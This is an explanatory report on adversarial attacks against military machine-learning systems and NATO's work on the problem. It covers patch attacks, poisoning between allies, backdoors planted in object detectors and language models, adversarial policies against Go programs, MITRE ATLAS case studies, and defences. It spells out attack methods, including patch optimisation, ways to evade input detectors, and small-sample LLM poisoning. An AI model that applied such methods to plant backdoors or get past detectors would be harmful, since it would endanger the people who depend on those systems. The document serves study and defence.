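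Researchers later standardised this kind of test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public ranking that by then covered more than 120 defended models. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The paper also replaces Croce and Hein's hand-picked combination of attacks with an automatic search for a good one.

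Researchers have been slower to agree on a broader definition. Tocchetti and colleagues, whose review covers papers published up to July 2022, call robustness "ill-defined". Some researchers mean resistance to deliberate attacks, others mean resistance to natural changes such as noise, and a common general definition concerns errors in the model's own parameters. A model could do well in one sense and badly in another. The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU states, cites the published version of ISO/IEC 22989 for robustness in a list of properties that make AI trustworthy. The NATO survey draws on the same standard for the term, though the standard's definition leaves the tester to choose the circumstances.

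Safety engineers base measurement on the system's intended use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) links the performance required of a model to the safety of the whole system. Developers must define the system's operating conditions and sample data from them. The surrounding system must then ensure that the model receives only the kinds of inputs it was built for. This defines the operational set in the NATO survey more precisely. It helps less against an attacker, who does not sample inputs and may design an image that passes as an ordinary one.

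The older measures work poorly for language models. Changing one word can reverse the correct answer to a question, and an attacker can usually write an entirely new prompt, so limiting the size of the change makes little sense. In 2025 and 2026, testers commonly report the share of attacks that succeed, sometimes with the number of attempts or the cost. A low success rate may only mean that the testers' attacks were poor, a weakness Croce and Hein also found in image tests.

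### Allies who train and fight together

Two measurement problems in the survey arise when allies work together, and the first concerns poisoning. Allies that want to train models jointly without handing over their raw data can each train on their own data and share only what their models have learned, usually as changes to the weights. An opponent that controls one member of the network can use these exchanges to poison the others' models. De Marchi and colleagues suggest counting the training rounds this takes.

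That number depends on the weight at which the backdoor starts working and on how many allies take part, as a simple example shows. Suppose five allies, one of them compromised, share a weight that starts at its correct value, 0. In each round, the four honest allies return a value halfway between the current one and 0, the compromised ally returns 10, the highest value the network accepts, and the network averages the five. The shared weight rises to 2, then 2.8, then 3.12, and levels off at about 3.33. The attacker therefore needs three rounds to activate a backdoor that starts working at 3, and can never activate one that needs 3.5. With ten allies, one of them compromised, the weight levels off at about 1.8, so both backdoors fail.

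The count is useful because it shows how long defenders have to notice an attack. But it applies only to one network with one set of rules. Adding a member, changing the cap on updates or having a second compromised ally can change the result from "never" to a few rounds.

The second problem is harder, and de Marchi and colleagues leave it unsolved. The robustness scores of separate models do not determine the robustness of the system that combines them. Suppose two countries' detectors examine the same ten pictures of vehicles, and an attacker can make each detector miss three. If an alarm from either detector is enough to alert the operator, the attacker has to fool both with the same altered picture, and the combined system misses between zero and three vehicles. If the system requires both alarms, fooling either detector is enough, and the system misses between three and six.

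Average distances are no better. Suppose an attacker needs to change one picture by 1 level and another by 9 levels to fool the first country's detector, and the reverse for the second country's. Both detectors have an average distance of 5. If the system requires both alarms, the attacker can target the weaker detector for each picture and needs a change of only 1 level. If either alarm is enough, the attacker must fool both detectors, which takes at least 9 levels and possibly far more, because a change that fools one may not fool the other.

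If both countries adapted the same free detector, however, one altered picture may well fool both, in which case the second detector adds little protection. To check for shared weaknesses, allies would have to compare their models or their failures picture by picture, and a list of pictures that defeat a country's detector would be useful to an opponent.

Robustness also depends on the attacker's aim. If the system accepts an alarm from either detector, it is harder to hide a vehicle but easier to create a false alarm, since the attacker has to fool only one detector. Requiring both alarms has the opposite effect. A single robustness score for the combined system would obscure this trade-off.

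In many military systems, the models work in sequence. One country's detector might find objects in a video, a second country's classifier identify them, and a third country's software recommend a response. An attacker may not need to attack the classifier directly to make it fail. The classifier's developers will have tested it on properly framed pictures of vehicles. If an attack shifts the detector's frame so that it cuts off half of each vehicle, the classifier's test score doesn't apply to the pictures it receives.

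Testing the combined system as a whole would be difficult. A serious test would require white-box access to every model, so each ally would have to reveal how its model works and where it fails. The test would also have to be repeated whenever an ally retrained its model. Coalitions change from one operation to the next, and five national models can form 26 combinations of two or more, not counting the different ways of connecting them.

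## Attack experiments presented to NATO in 2021

The IST-169 survey explained how to measure attacks, and other papers at the same symposium, IST-190, described attack experiments. The symposium took place online on 5 and 6 October 2021 and included 34 papers. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a university laboratory that works mainly for the US government, reported on adversarial patterns and a backdoor. The US Naval Research Laboratory and its partners studied machines that learn by imitation and machines that compete with each other.

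### Patches that work from many angles

An adversarial patch is a patterned area, such as a sticker, that an attacker adds to a scene to make a model misread it. In early research, evasion attacks mostly changed every pixel of an image slightly. RAND, a US research institute, considers that impractical in the physical world because an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. A patch avoids this problem because it only has to be visible to the camera.

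The camera will rarely see the patch exactly as its designer drew it, so researchers train patches over a range of transformations. A program pastes the patch into many images, each time turned, resized or moved at random, and adjusts the pattern to increase its average success. The patch p should maximise

E[s(x, t(p))]

where x is a random image, t is a random transformation and s is the model's score for the answer the attacker wants.

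The APL researchers found a trade-off between the range of angles at which a patch works and how often it succeeds. A patch has one pattern for all the angles it is trained on, and the best pattern for one angle is seldom the best for another. For example, a patch trained on rotations of up to 10° either way might succeed 90% of the time within that range and 10% outside it, while a patch trained on the full circle might succeed 60% of the time at any angle. The first patch would be better against a fixed camera above a gate, where trucks always appear at the same angle. Against a drone, which may arrive from any direction, the second would be better because the first would succeed only about 14% of the time over the full circle.

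Size is a further difficulty, since a large patch fools a model more often but is also easier for people to notice. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, present semi-transparent patches as a way around this limit. If a patch has opacity α, each pixel in the altered image is a mixture:

α × patch + (1 − α) × background

With α at 0.3, the patch can change a pixel by at most 30% of the full brightness range, so it can cover a larger area without hiding what is underneath. The two training aims conflict because a fainter patch attracts less attention but has less influence on the model.

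A computer can mix the two layers exactly, but a real transparent film would look different depending on the sunlight and the paint beneath it. A film designed for a green truck might therefore fail on a sand-coloured one.

### When the camera moves

*Patch Attack Invariance* (Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina, 2021) tested how well patch attacks work when the patch's position and angle change in three dimensions. Rotating a patch within the image plane leaves its shape unchanged, but when a camera moves around an object, the patch also tilts away from the lens and looks squashed. The paper introduced a measure called mean attack success over transformations, which averages a patch's success over a range of viewpoints.

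Training on a wider range of rotations and distances improved success over the full range of the test, but success still fell to zero when the patch tilted about 60° away from the camera in either direction. At 60° a flat patch appears half as wide as from the front, so the attack fails even though much of the pattern is still visible.

If the same limit applies to aerial detectors, it seriously constrains a patch that lies flat on a truck roof. A drone flying at 100 metres sees the roof at less than 60° from the vertical only while its horizontal distance from the truck is below 173 metres (100 × tan 60°). At 20 metres per second, a drone that passes directly overhead crosses this zone in about 17 seconds, and its camera may have a clear view of the truck before and after.

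An attacker could respond by changing the pattern as the camera moves, for instance on a screen. Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023), in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, optimised such attacks along whole camera paths. The adaptive attacks could do better than fixed patches, chiefly when the camera was moving towards the pattern, as it would on a car. A changing display is harder to hide and needs a way to track the observer, so it is a less obvious choice for a parked truck.

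### Attacks on vehicle detectors since then

Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patches outdoors by placing them on or near cars and photographing them from overhead. The patches significantly reduced the detector's performance. The experiment also highlighted problems that a laboratory test can miss, including changes in light and weather and the distance between camera and target.

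A 2024 experiment tested a white-box attack that digitally altered video of military and civilian vehicles 1,000 to 5,000 metres away. The attack was trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres, but it cut the detector's median score at the other ranges by more than 95%. The score, mean average precision, combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct.

That result is alarming for anyone whose video passes through a network that an enemy has entered. It is much weaker evidence of what an enemy can do with paint and stickers, because the attacker needed access to both the model's internals and the images. RAND's objection to noise attacks applies here too.

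RAND argues that many attacks meant to hide objects are infeasible in military operations because they require too much knowledge of the model, and because older methods of concealment can be cheaper and more effective. An adversarial patch is more likely to be useful when the attacker can't cover the object or wants the model to identify it as something specific, such as a civilian bus.

### Testing the whole system

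The APL researchers argued that an assessment should cover the whole system, not just the model. A camera, image processing, a tracker, other sensors and an operator may all come between a scene and a decision, and each can block or worsen an attack that works on the model.

As with the two allied detectors, the rule for raising an alarm can change the result. Suppose a patch hides a truck from the model in 80% of video frames, and each frame is independent. If one detection in five frames is enough for an alarm, the system misses the truck 33% of the time. If the designers require three detections in five frames to reduce false alarms, the system misses it 94% of the time. A test of the model alone would give 80% for either system. Real frames aren't independent, because a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the two systems' miss rates would be closer to 80%.

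A human analyst watching the same video might miss a grey truck but would probably notice one with a garish pattern on its roof. That protection disappears if the software shows analysts only the frames in which it has detected something.

Tests on commercial cars have since supported the APL argument. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the cars' sign-reading systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than tests on academic models had suggested.

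One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool the model continuously until the car has passed. An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign may need to fool the model only briefly, because the system then keeps the false sign in memory. Measuring a model's accuracy under attack cannot show that this memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier.

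A military tracker that keeps a vehicle on the screen after the detector loses it would probably behave similarly. It would reduce the value of a roof patch that works for 17 seconds, but it could also keep a decoy on the map long after the detector stopped mistaking it for a tank.

A whole-system test with aircraft, vehicles and operators may allow only a few dozen attempts, whereas researchers can try a patch on a model thousands of times in an afternoon. If an attack fails in 30 out of 30 independent trials, its true success rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Testers therefore still need model tests to choose which attacks to try in the field.

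### The teddy-bear backdoor

A backdoor from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) caused a common object detector to label people as teddy bears if they wore a particular trigger. According to APL, one of its researchers trained the backdoor into its copy of a popular network "in a matter of hours". Mike Wolmetz, who managed research on human and machine intelligence there, called the backdoor "completely undetectable, for now". He described the problem as very asymmetric, because vulnerabilities are easy to insert and often impossible to detect.

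The teddy bear was a harmless choice, but the same method could make a guard system ignore an intruder. Testers can't try every trigger, because the number of possible patterns for even a 32 × 32 pixel colour patch has more than 7,000 digits. They therefore have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual weights or one label that is suspiciously easy to produce.

A detection method that APL reported at the symposium was only slightly over 20% accurate. Whether that is better than guessing depends on the task. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of clean and tampered cases, but only 1% on a test with 100 possible answers. In either case, a buyer could not rely on the method to clear a model for service.

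Later research has strengthened the claim that backdoors are easy to insert. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors in language models during training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so subtler behaviour may require a different number of documents.

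There is a theoretical reason to doubt that testing will ever detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used digital signatures to construct a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can activate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test that only queries the model can find it. They also showed that, for certain kinds of model, even a tester with the weights and the training data could not find a backdoor.

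Their proof concerns backdoors designed to be undetectable, so a cruder one such as APL's may still be detectable. But a scan that finds nothing cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled supplier. Armed forces have more to gain from controlling who trains a model and where the data come from than from scanning it. This is also why the IST-169 group wanted to know what documentation a customer should demand.

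### Looking for inputs that don't belong

Another defence is to check each input before trusting the model's answer. The symposium apparently included a paper on detecting adversarial inputs with data manifolds, although the independent evaluator's report seems to attach that title to a different paper. The closest match outside the symposium is *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, by Jha, Jang and colleagues, from a US military communications conference in 2018. One of its four authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. There is no established connection between the two papers.

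A manifold here is a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Pictures of real objects occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Jha and colleagues estimate the surface that the training examples lie on, then measure a new input's distance from it. A large distance suggests that someone has altered the input.

If a model has two inputs and they are equal in every training example, the examples all lie on the line y = x. A normal input of (0.5, 0.5) is at distance zero from that line. If an attacker changes it to (0.7, 0.3), the distance is 0.4 divided by √2, or about 0.28, and a detector with a limit of 0.1 would reject it.

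In the experiments, adversarial examples lay farther from the surface than ordinary inputs. The distance grew with the attack's confidence, meaning how strongly the altered input led the model to the wrong answer, so the most effective attacks were the easiest to detect.

However, an attacker who knows about the detector can adapt to it. In the two-input example, changing (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7) moves the input just as far but keeps it on the line, so the detector measures a distance of zero. If the classifier also gives the wrong answer for the new input, the attack succeeds undetected. An attacker can also choose an example that stays close to the surface and only barely fools the model. White-box testing has to include the detector as well as the classifier, or it will overestimate the protection.

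Some of the same researchers later examined a related defence that moves a suspicious input to the nearest point on the surface before classifying it. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) reports that existing defences of this kind were still vulnerable despite their promising theory, and attributes part of the problem to the surface's shape. Pictures of tanks and pictures of ships may form two separate pieces, but the software that approximates them typically produces one connected piece. This piece includes images in the gap that are neither tanks nor ships, and the defence may move an input to one of them. The paper proposes giving the software information about the separate classes.

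Rare but genuine inputs are a problem for any such detector. An untampered picture of a vehicle with unfamiliar battle damage may differ greatly from the training pictures. If the detector rejects such pictures, an opponent could benefit simply by making the battlefield look unusual.

### Corrupted demonstrations

The Naval Research Laboratory and its partners studied systems that choose actions. One subject was learning from demonstrations, in which a machine learns from recordings of an expert which action to take in each situation. An enemy who can alter the recordings can corrupt the machine's behaviour.

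Corrupting a minority of the recordings a vehicle learns from can be enough to make it crash. Suppose an unmanned boat learns to avoid a buoy from 20 demonstrations. In 14 of them, the expert steers 30° to the left. An enemy has altered the other six to show a 30° turn to the right. If the boat learns the average, it steers only 12° to the left and may hit the buoy, even though none of the demonstrations showed a collision. If it learned the most common turn instead, it would pass safely, so the damage depends on the learning method as well as the number of corrupted recordings.

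Errors can also build up. A boat that strays slightly from the expert's route may enter a situation none of the recordings cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. An enemy might therefore need to alter only a few moments in a long recording.

The simplest defence is to discard any suspicious demonstration, but this wastes a lot of good material if the enemy changed only part of it. *Divide and Repair* (2023), by Prithviraj Dasgupta of the Naval Research Laboratory, describes an alternative. The method compares the paths in the demonstrations, removes sections that differ too much in space or timing, and trains the learner on the rest. In a simple spacecraft-landing computer game, it prevented corrupted demonstrations from degrading the learner's performance.

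Other researchers assigned each demonstration a weight, which the learning algorithm lowered if the demonstration looked adversarial. This approach outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real robots.

These defences need a way to decide which behaviour is genuine. If most recordings are genuine, the altered ones stand out. But the algorithm may discard the wrong recordings if the enemy controls most of them, or if the only skilled operator in the set does something unusual for a good reason. A small set of recordings from a trusted source would help, though it has to cover the situations that matter.

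### Capture the flag

The laboratory and its partners also had AI systems play capture the flag against each other. In the usual form of the game, each side tries to take the other's flag and bring it home without being tagged. The game suits research on adversaries because each player has to attack and defend, and the best move depends on what the opponent does.

The game is also hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, but a beginner may make thousands of moves before it captures a flag. John Kliem and Dasgupta addressed this in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) by adding rewards for intermediate events in a simulated two-player marine version of the game. The added rewards improved the player's performance and shortened its training. Suitable rewards also helped it compete against opponents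 of different skill levels.

Doing well against several opponents is still weaker evidence than it appears. In a game, an attacker doesn't need to alter the other side's images or data, because its own legal moves are part of what the other side observes. The attacker can train a player solely to find one opponent's weaknesses. Researchers call such a player an adversarial policy.

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained against KataGo, a leading Go program. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They had found positions in which KataGo made serious mistakes, but they weren't good at Go in general.

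Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025): training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program.

Go gives the defender unusually favourable conditions, with fixed rules, a fully visible board and as many practice games as its developers can run. A military system has none of these advantages. However, the attackers in the Go experiments played a very large number of games against their target, which an enemy could do against a military system only with a copy or good imitation of it.

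## From exploratory team to task groups, 2023 and 2024

At the 2021 symposium, laboratories presented their own experiments. The IST panel then organised joint work on the problem, starting two exploratory teams in 2023 and planning three research task groups for 2024. The lists issued by the STO and national defence bodies give little more than the task groups' titles and dates. However, one of the three, IST-221, works on defences, and the open literature is large enough to show which defences its members can choose from.

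### Two teams led from MITRE

MITRE staff led both exploratory teams that started in Paris in March 2023. Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras led IST-ET-124, whose title in NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* is "Using an AI Maturity Model to Accelerate Successful AI Adoption". A maturity model is a graded checklist of how ready an organisation is for something. MITRE's version, as Trifiletti describes it, begins with whether the organisation has rules for AI, data to feed it, people who can operate it and a budget to maintain it. The team was adapting the checklist so that groups within NATO could measure their progress.

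Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville led IST-ET-125, "Evolving Threat Landscape for Coalition AI/ML Systems". Liaghati had helped create MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the team grew out of the community of more than 80 organisations that contributed to ATLAS. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, Liaghati described frequent video calls and at least two in-person meetings a year. The members were working out which attacks already seen in industry or government would apply to ways NATO uses AI.

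The two subjects are closely connected. Liaghati gave Trifiletti the example of an officer who has to make a decision with an AI tool he or she doesn't fully understand, and who goes back to older methods because they are familiar. Officers may therefore not use such a tool even after their army has bought it.

### How ATLAS breaks down an attack

ATLAS began around 2020 as a table of threats that MITRE drew up with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies. Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave on computer networks. A "tactic" is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting access to a model, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. A case study sets out a real attack as a sequence of techniques.

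Liaghati gave DefenseScoop the example of a fraud against the Shanghai tax authority, which used facial recognition to check taxpayers' identities. Two people exploited this check for two and a half years and, according to Liaghati, swindled the authority out of $77 million. Press reports of the prosecution in 2021 gave roughly that sum as the face value of the false invoices, so their profit was probably smaller.

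The first two columns below follow the ATLAS case study in outline. The third gives examples of what might have stopped the pair.

| Stage | What the pair did | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Bought identity details and sharp face photographs, cheap phones with modified software, and a program that turns a photograph into a video of a blinking face | Few that a tax office controls |
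| Access to the model | Opened the tax system's ordinary identity check | Refusing phones with modified software |
| Evasion | Fed the video into the check in place of the camera's picture | Asking the user for an unpredictable movement |
| Impact | Issued false invoices through a shell company | Flagging new companies with unusual invoices |

The face-comparison component may have worked as intended, because the face in the video did match the face on record. The pair did not need to alter pixels within some limit ε, so a model trained to resist such changes would also have let them in. The attack worked because the software was built on the assumption that the picture came from the camera. An intruder who gets between a drone's camera and its detector could exploit the same assumption, which is another reason to test whole systems, as the Johns Hopkins researchers recommended.

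A sequence like this helps defenders because they need to block only one essential step. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each defense, since a record of past attacks doesn't show how likely the same technique is to work on a navy's own equipment.

### Sharing threats and practising attacks

IST-ET-125 aimed to share protected information about threats and vulnerabilities, improve defences, and develop exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. Sharing was an early priority. Executives at Microsoft and Google had told Liaghati that they couldn't simply call a competitor about a flaw in their own system, even when it probably affected both companies. MITRE's solution was to collect reports, remove the names and pass the results back to everyone. Trifiletti cites a US aviation safety programme that works this way.

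MITRE launched a scheme of this kind for companies in October 2024, in which contributors receive anonymised reports of AI incidents from one another. It was connected to the Secure AI project, which let companies help improve ATLAS. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), that project began in 2024 and finished a phase of research with the ATLAS updates of April 2026. The project's contributors included CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group.

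It is unclear whether allied armed forces have an equivalent. One would be harder to build, because removing a contributor's name protects them only if many others could have sent the same report. If only one navy uses a certain sonar classifier, a report of its weaknesses identifies that navy even with the name removed.

It is also unclear whether the team ever held a red-team exercise. Tools for one existed, including Arsenal, software that MITRE and Microsoft released in March 2023 for rehearsing attacks on machine learning systems. But a year is little time to agree on targets and rules with a dozen governments, and Liaghati hoped that a three-year task group would follow. NATO intended to use both teams' findings when it updated its AI strategy.

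### Three task groups

The Czech military research institute publishes lists of STO proposals that Czech experts may join, and these narrow down when the task groups took shape. In July 2023, Vojenský technický ústav's *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO jaro 2023* (2023) included a symposium on AI security but none of the three groups. All three appear that December in Vojenský technický ústav's *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO podzim 2023* (2023):

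| Group | Title | Proposed start |
|---|---|---|
| IST-221 | Defense against adversarial attacks on machine learning systems | 1 March 2024 |
| IST-214 | Enabling AI Adoption for Enhanced Defense Interoperability | 15 April 2024 |
| IST-215 | AI Assurance & Security | 15 April 2024 |

NATO STO then included them among the activities starting in 2024. A later list, the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler*, shows all three as under way, with dates of 2024 to 2027.

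None of these lists gives a group's mandate, lead nation or members. Under the STO's usual rules, at least four nations must have backed each proposal, and the groups' technical reports are probably due in 2027 or later. The Czech institute marks all three groups as NATO Unclassified, which is separate from its "NATO Public Release" category, so some of their work may not be made public.

The titles suggest how IST-215 and IST-221 divide the work. Liaghati and Baker (2024) present security as one part of AI assurance, alongside qualities such as safety, reliability and robustness. If IST-215 uses the term in this sense, it has the broader subject. For a new ship classifier, IST-215 might ask what evidence a navy should demand before accepting it, while IST-221 might ask how to stop a painted deck from fooling it. The groups would still need each other's results, because assuring a classifier's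 security requires attacking it, and buyers need a way to check that a defence works.

The link to the exploratory teams is also inferred, though the inference is fairly strong for two of the groups. IST-214 and IST-215 have consecutive numbers and the same proposed start date, about a year after the teams began, and their subjects match those of IST-ET-124 and IST-ET-125. Trifiletti and Liaghati both said the teams might become task groups. The Czech institute expected the exploratory topics of 2023 to return in other forms in 2024. However, it was writing about exploratory teams in general, and its table includes neither of the MITRE-led teams.

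The evidence that IST-221 grew out of IST-ET-125 is weaker. Improving defences was one of the exploratory team's aims, but IST-221 has a different start date and may have come from another proposal.

### What a defence group has to work with

*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a survey by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues for the Dutch research organisation TNO, counted 24 papers on adversarial machine learning in the cyber domain from 2014 and 5,415 from 2023. Many of the supposedly new defences in the survey were small variations on old ones, and most dealt with evasion. General solutions are rare. OODA Loop's *The Challenges of and Defending Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes a race in which one group proposes a defence and others show that it doesn't work.

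### Adversarial training

The most studied defence is to attack the model while it is learning. For each labelled image, the training program runs an attack to find the change within ε that increases the model's error most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image, keeps the correct label, and moves on. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

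Here L is the error, x the image and y its correct label. With ε set to zero, this is ordinary training.

Such training can make the four-input classifier from the worked example harder to attack. Its weights were 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the picture with readings 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 scored 0.30, so an attacker needed an ε above 0.15. Suppose adversarial training moves all the weight to the first two readings, which differ more and are harder to cancel out. The weights become 1, −1, 0 and 0, the score rises to 0.40, and the attacker needs an ε above 0.20.

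But the new classifier uses only half the evidence. For another vehicle, with readings 0.45, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.2, the old weights give a score of 0.25 and detect it, while the new ones give −0.10 and miss it, even without an attack. Adversarial training often causes some loss of ordinary accuracy. It also takes more computing time. If the attack takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

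The protection also depends on which attacks the model was trained on. Training on faint changes to every pixel doesn't prepare a detector for a brightly coloured patch. Brink and colleagues see choosing representative attacks as the main difficulty, and they recommend repeating the training as new attacks appear. They still rate the method highly, partly because developers can add it whenever they retrain a model already in service.

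Progress has been slow even on a favourable benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024) reached 74% accuracy on small colour photographs under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combined test. The best models classify nearly all of these photographs correctly when there is no attack. Bartoldson et al. predict that with larger models and more data, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. People may do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels, so part of the remaining gap may be a fault in the test.

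### Cleaning and coarsening the data

Defenders can use less computation by removing the attack before the input reaches the model. In feature squeezing, the defender reduces the number of colours or smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a program might replace 256 brightness levels with 8 bands, each 32 levels wide. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108, both values fall in the band from 96 to 127 and the change disappears.

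But a pixel raised from 92 to 100 crosses into the next band, and squeezing turns the 8-level change into one of 32 levels. If brightness values are spread evenly, a rise of 8 levels crosses a boundary a quarter of the time, so the average change is still 8. Squeezing helps most with pictures such as scanned text, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white and far from a boundary. It is likely to help less with aerial photographs. Smoothing can also blur out small objects in them, such as a distant truck that may be only a few pixels across.

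Squeezing can also help detect attacks. The system classifies both the original and the squeezed picture, and flags the input if the answers differ too much. Xu, Evans and Qi, who proposed the method in 2017, found that it stopped or weakened several attacks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) then showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that an attacker who knew about the squeezing could find changes that still worked after it.

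Many defences of this type look strong because they stop the attacker's tools from working. A small change within a band has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gradient attacks fail, as they did against the very confident model in Croce and Hein's study. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round this by treating the coarsening step as smooth when they computed the gradient. They examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients in some form. They defeated six of those completely and one partly.

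Cleaning training data to defend against poisoning is a separate task. Large public image collections often consist of web addresses and labels, and Brink and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy an expired address and put a new picture there. Collecting from varied sources at unpredictable times makes this harder, as does storing a digital fingerprint of each picture when somebody first checks it.

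If a model makes suspicious mistakes, its developers can use causal unlearning, which means removing part of the training data, retraining, and checking whether the mistake persists. If one bad picture among 10,000 is responsible, repeatedly halving the suspect set would find it in about 14 rounds. But a sensible attacker won't rely on one picture. If a backdoor needs 50 poisoned pictures and the attacker has planted 200 at random, removing half the data leaves about 100, and the backdoor still works. The developers must also have noticed a mistake before they can investigate it, which is unlikely if the trigger is hidden.

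### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular input. Certificates would end the race between attackers and defenders, but only for changes within that limit.

For a linear classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic, like the calculation that gave a limit of 0.15 for the original four-input classifier. For a neural network, one method starts with the range of values each input could take and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer up to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the network gives the correct label for every input in the starting ranges.

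These ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Suppose a network copies an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and later subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a program that tracks only ranges does not record that the copies are equal, so it reports a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up over many layers, and the method may fail to certify an answer that is safe.

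Randomised smoothing copes better with large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and because the old and new clouds overlap, the vote can't shift by much. If a share p of the copies receives the winning label, the certified distance is

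R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and p at 90%, R is about 0.64 under the L2 norm, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

A distance of 0.64 allows each of the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour image to change by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, if the change is spread evenly. It is too small to allow even a single black pixel to turn white. A certificate of this kind therefore gives no useful guarantee against a patch on a truck roof.

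The method also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. Even a vote with 1,000 copies would require running the model 25,000 times a second on ordinary video. Stronger noise extends the certified distance but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 method certified correct answers for 49% of images at a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised that to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with an image-generating model before classification.

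Some researchers have developed certificates for patches instead. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers part of the picture with a blank mask and moves the mask around, so that in at least one position it hides the entire patch. If the model gives the same answer every time, the system accepts it. If one masked picture produces a different answer, the system adds a second mask to that picture, in each position in turn. If the different answer never changes, the first mask has probably removed the patch, and the system accepts that answer. The certificate applies to any picture that the model classifies correctly under every possible pair of masks.

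With the same 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%. Of these certificates, this one is the closest to the painted-roof problem. But the defender has to guess the patch size in advance, and a truck in a wide aerial view may cover less than 2% of the picture, in which case the mask would hide the truck along with the patch.

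### Detecting attacks and backdoors

A system can try to detect an attack and raise an alert, instead of making the model resist it. It might measure how far an input lies from the training data, compare the outputs of several models, or monitor the model's error for sudden changes.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got past all of them. They included the detector in the attack's objective, so that the attack searched for a change that would fool the classifier and also look normal to the detector. A detector still makes an attack harder if the attacker doesn't know it is there.

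False alarms may be the bigger everyday problem. Video at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 900 alarms an hour, and the crew will soon switch it off. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss brief attacks.

A defender can inspect a model for backdoors before putting it into service. For each label, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. The patch might need 200 pixels for "tank" and 190 for "bus", but only 15 for "fishing boat". Such an outlier suggests that somebody has planted a trigger.

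The search works best for a small, fixed trigger. If an attacker instead uses a faint pattern across the whole image, or a combination of ordinary objects, there is no unusually small patch to find.

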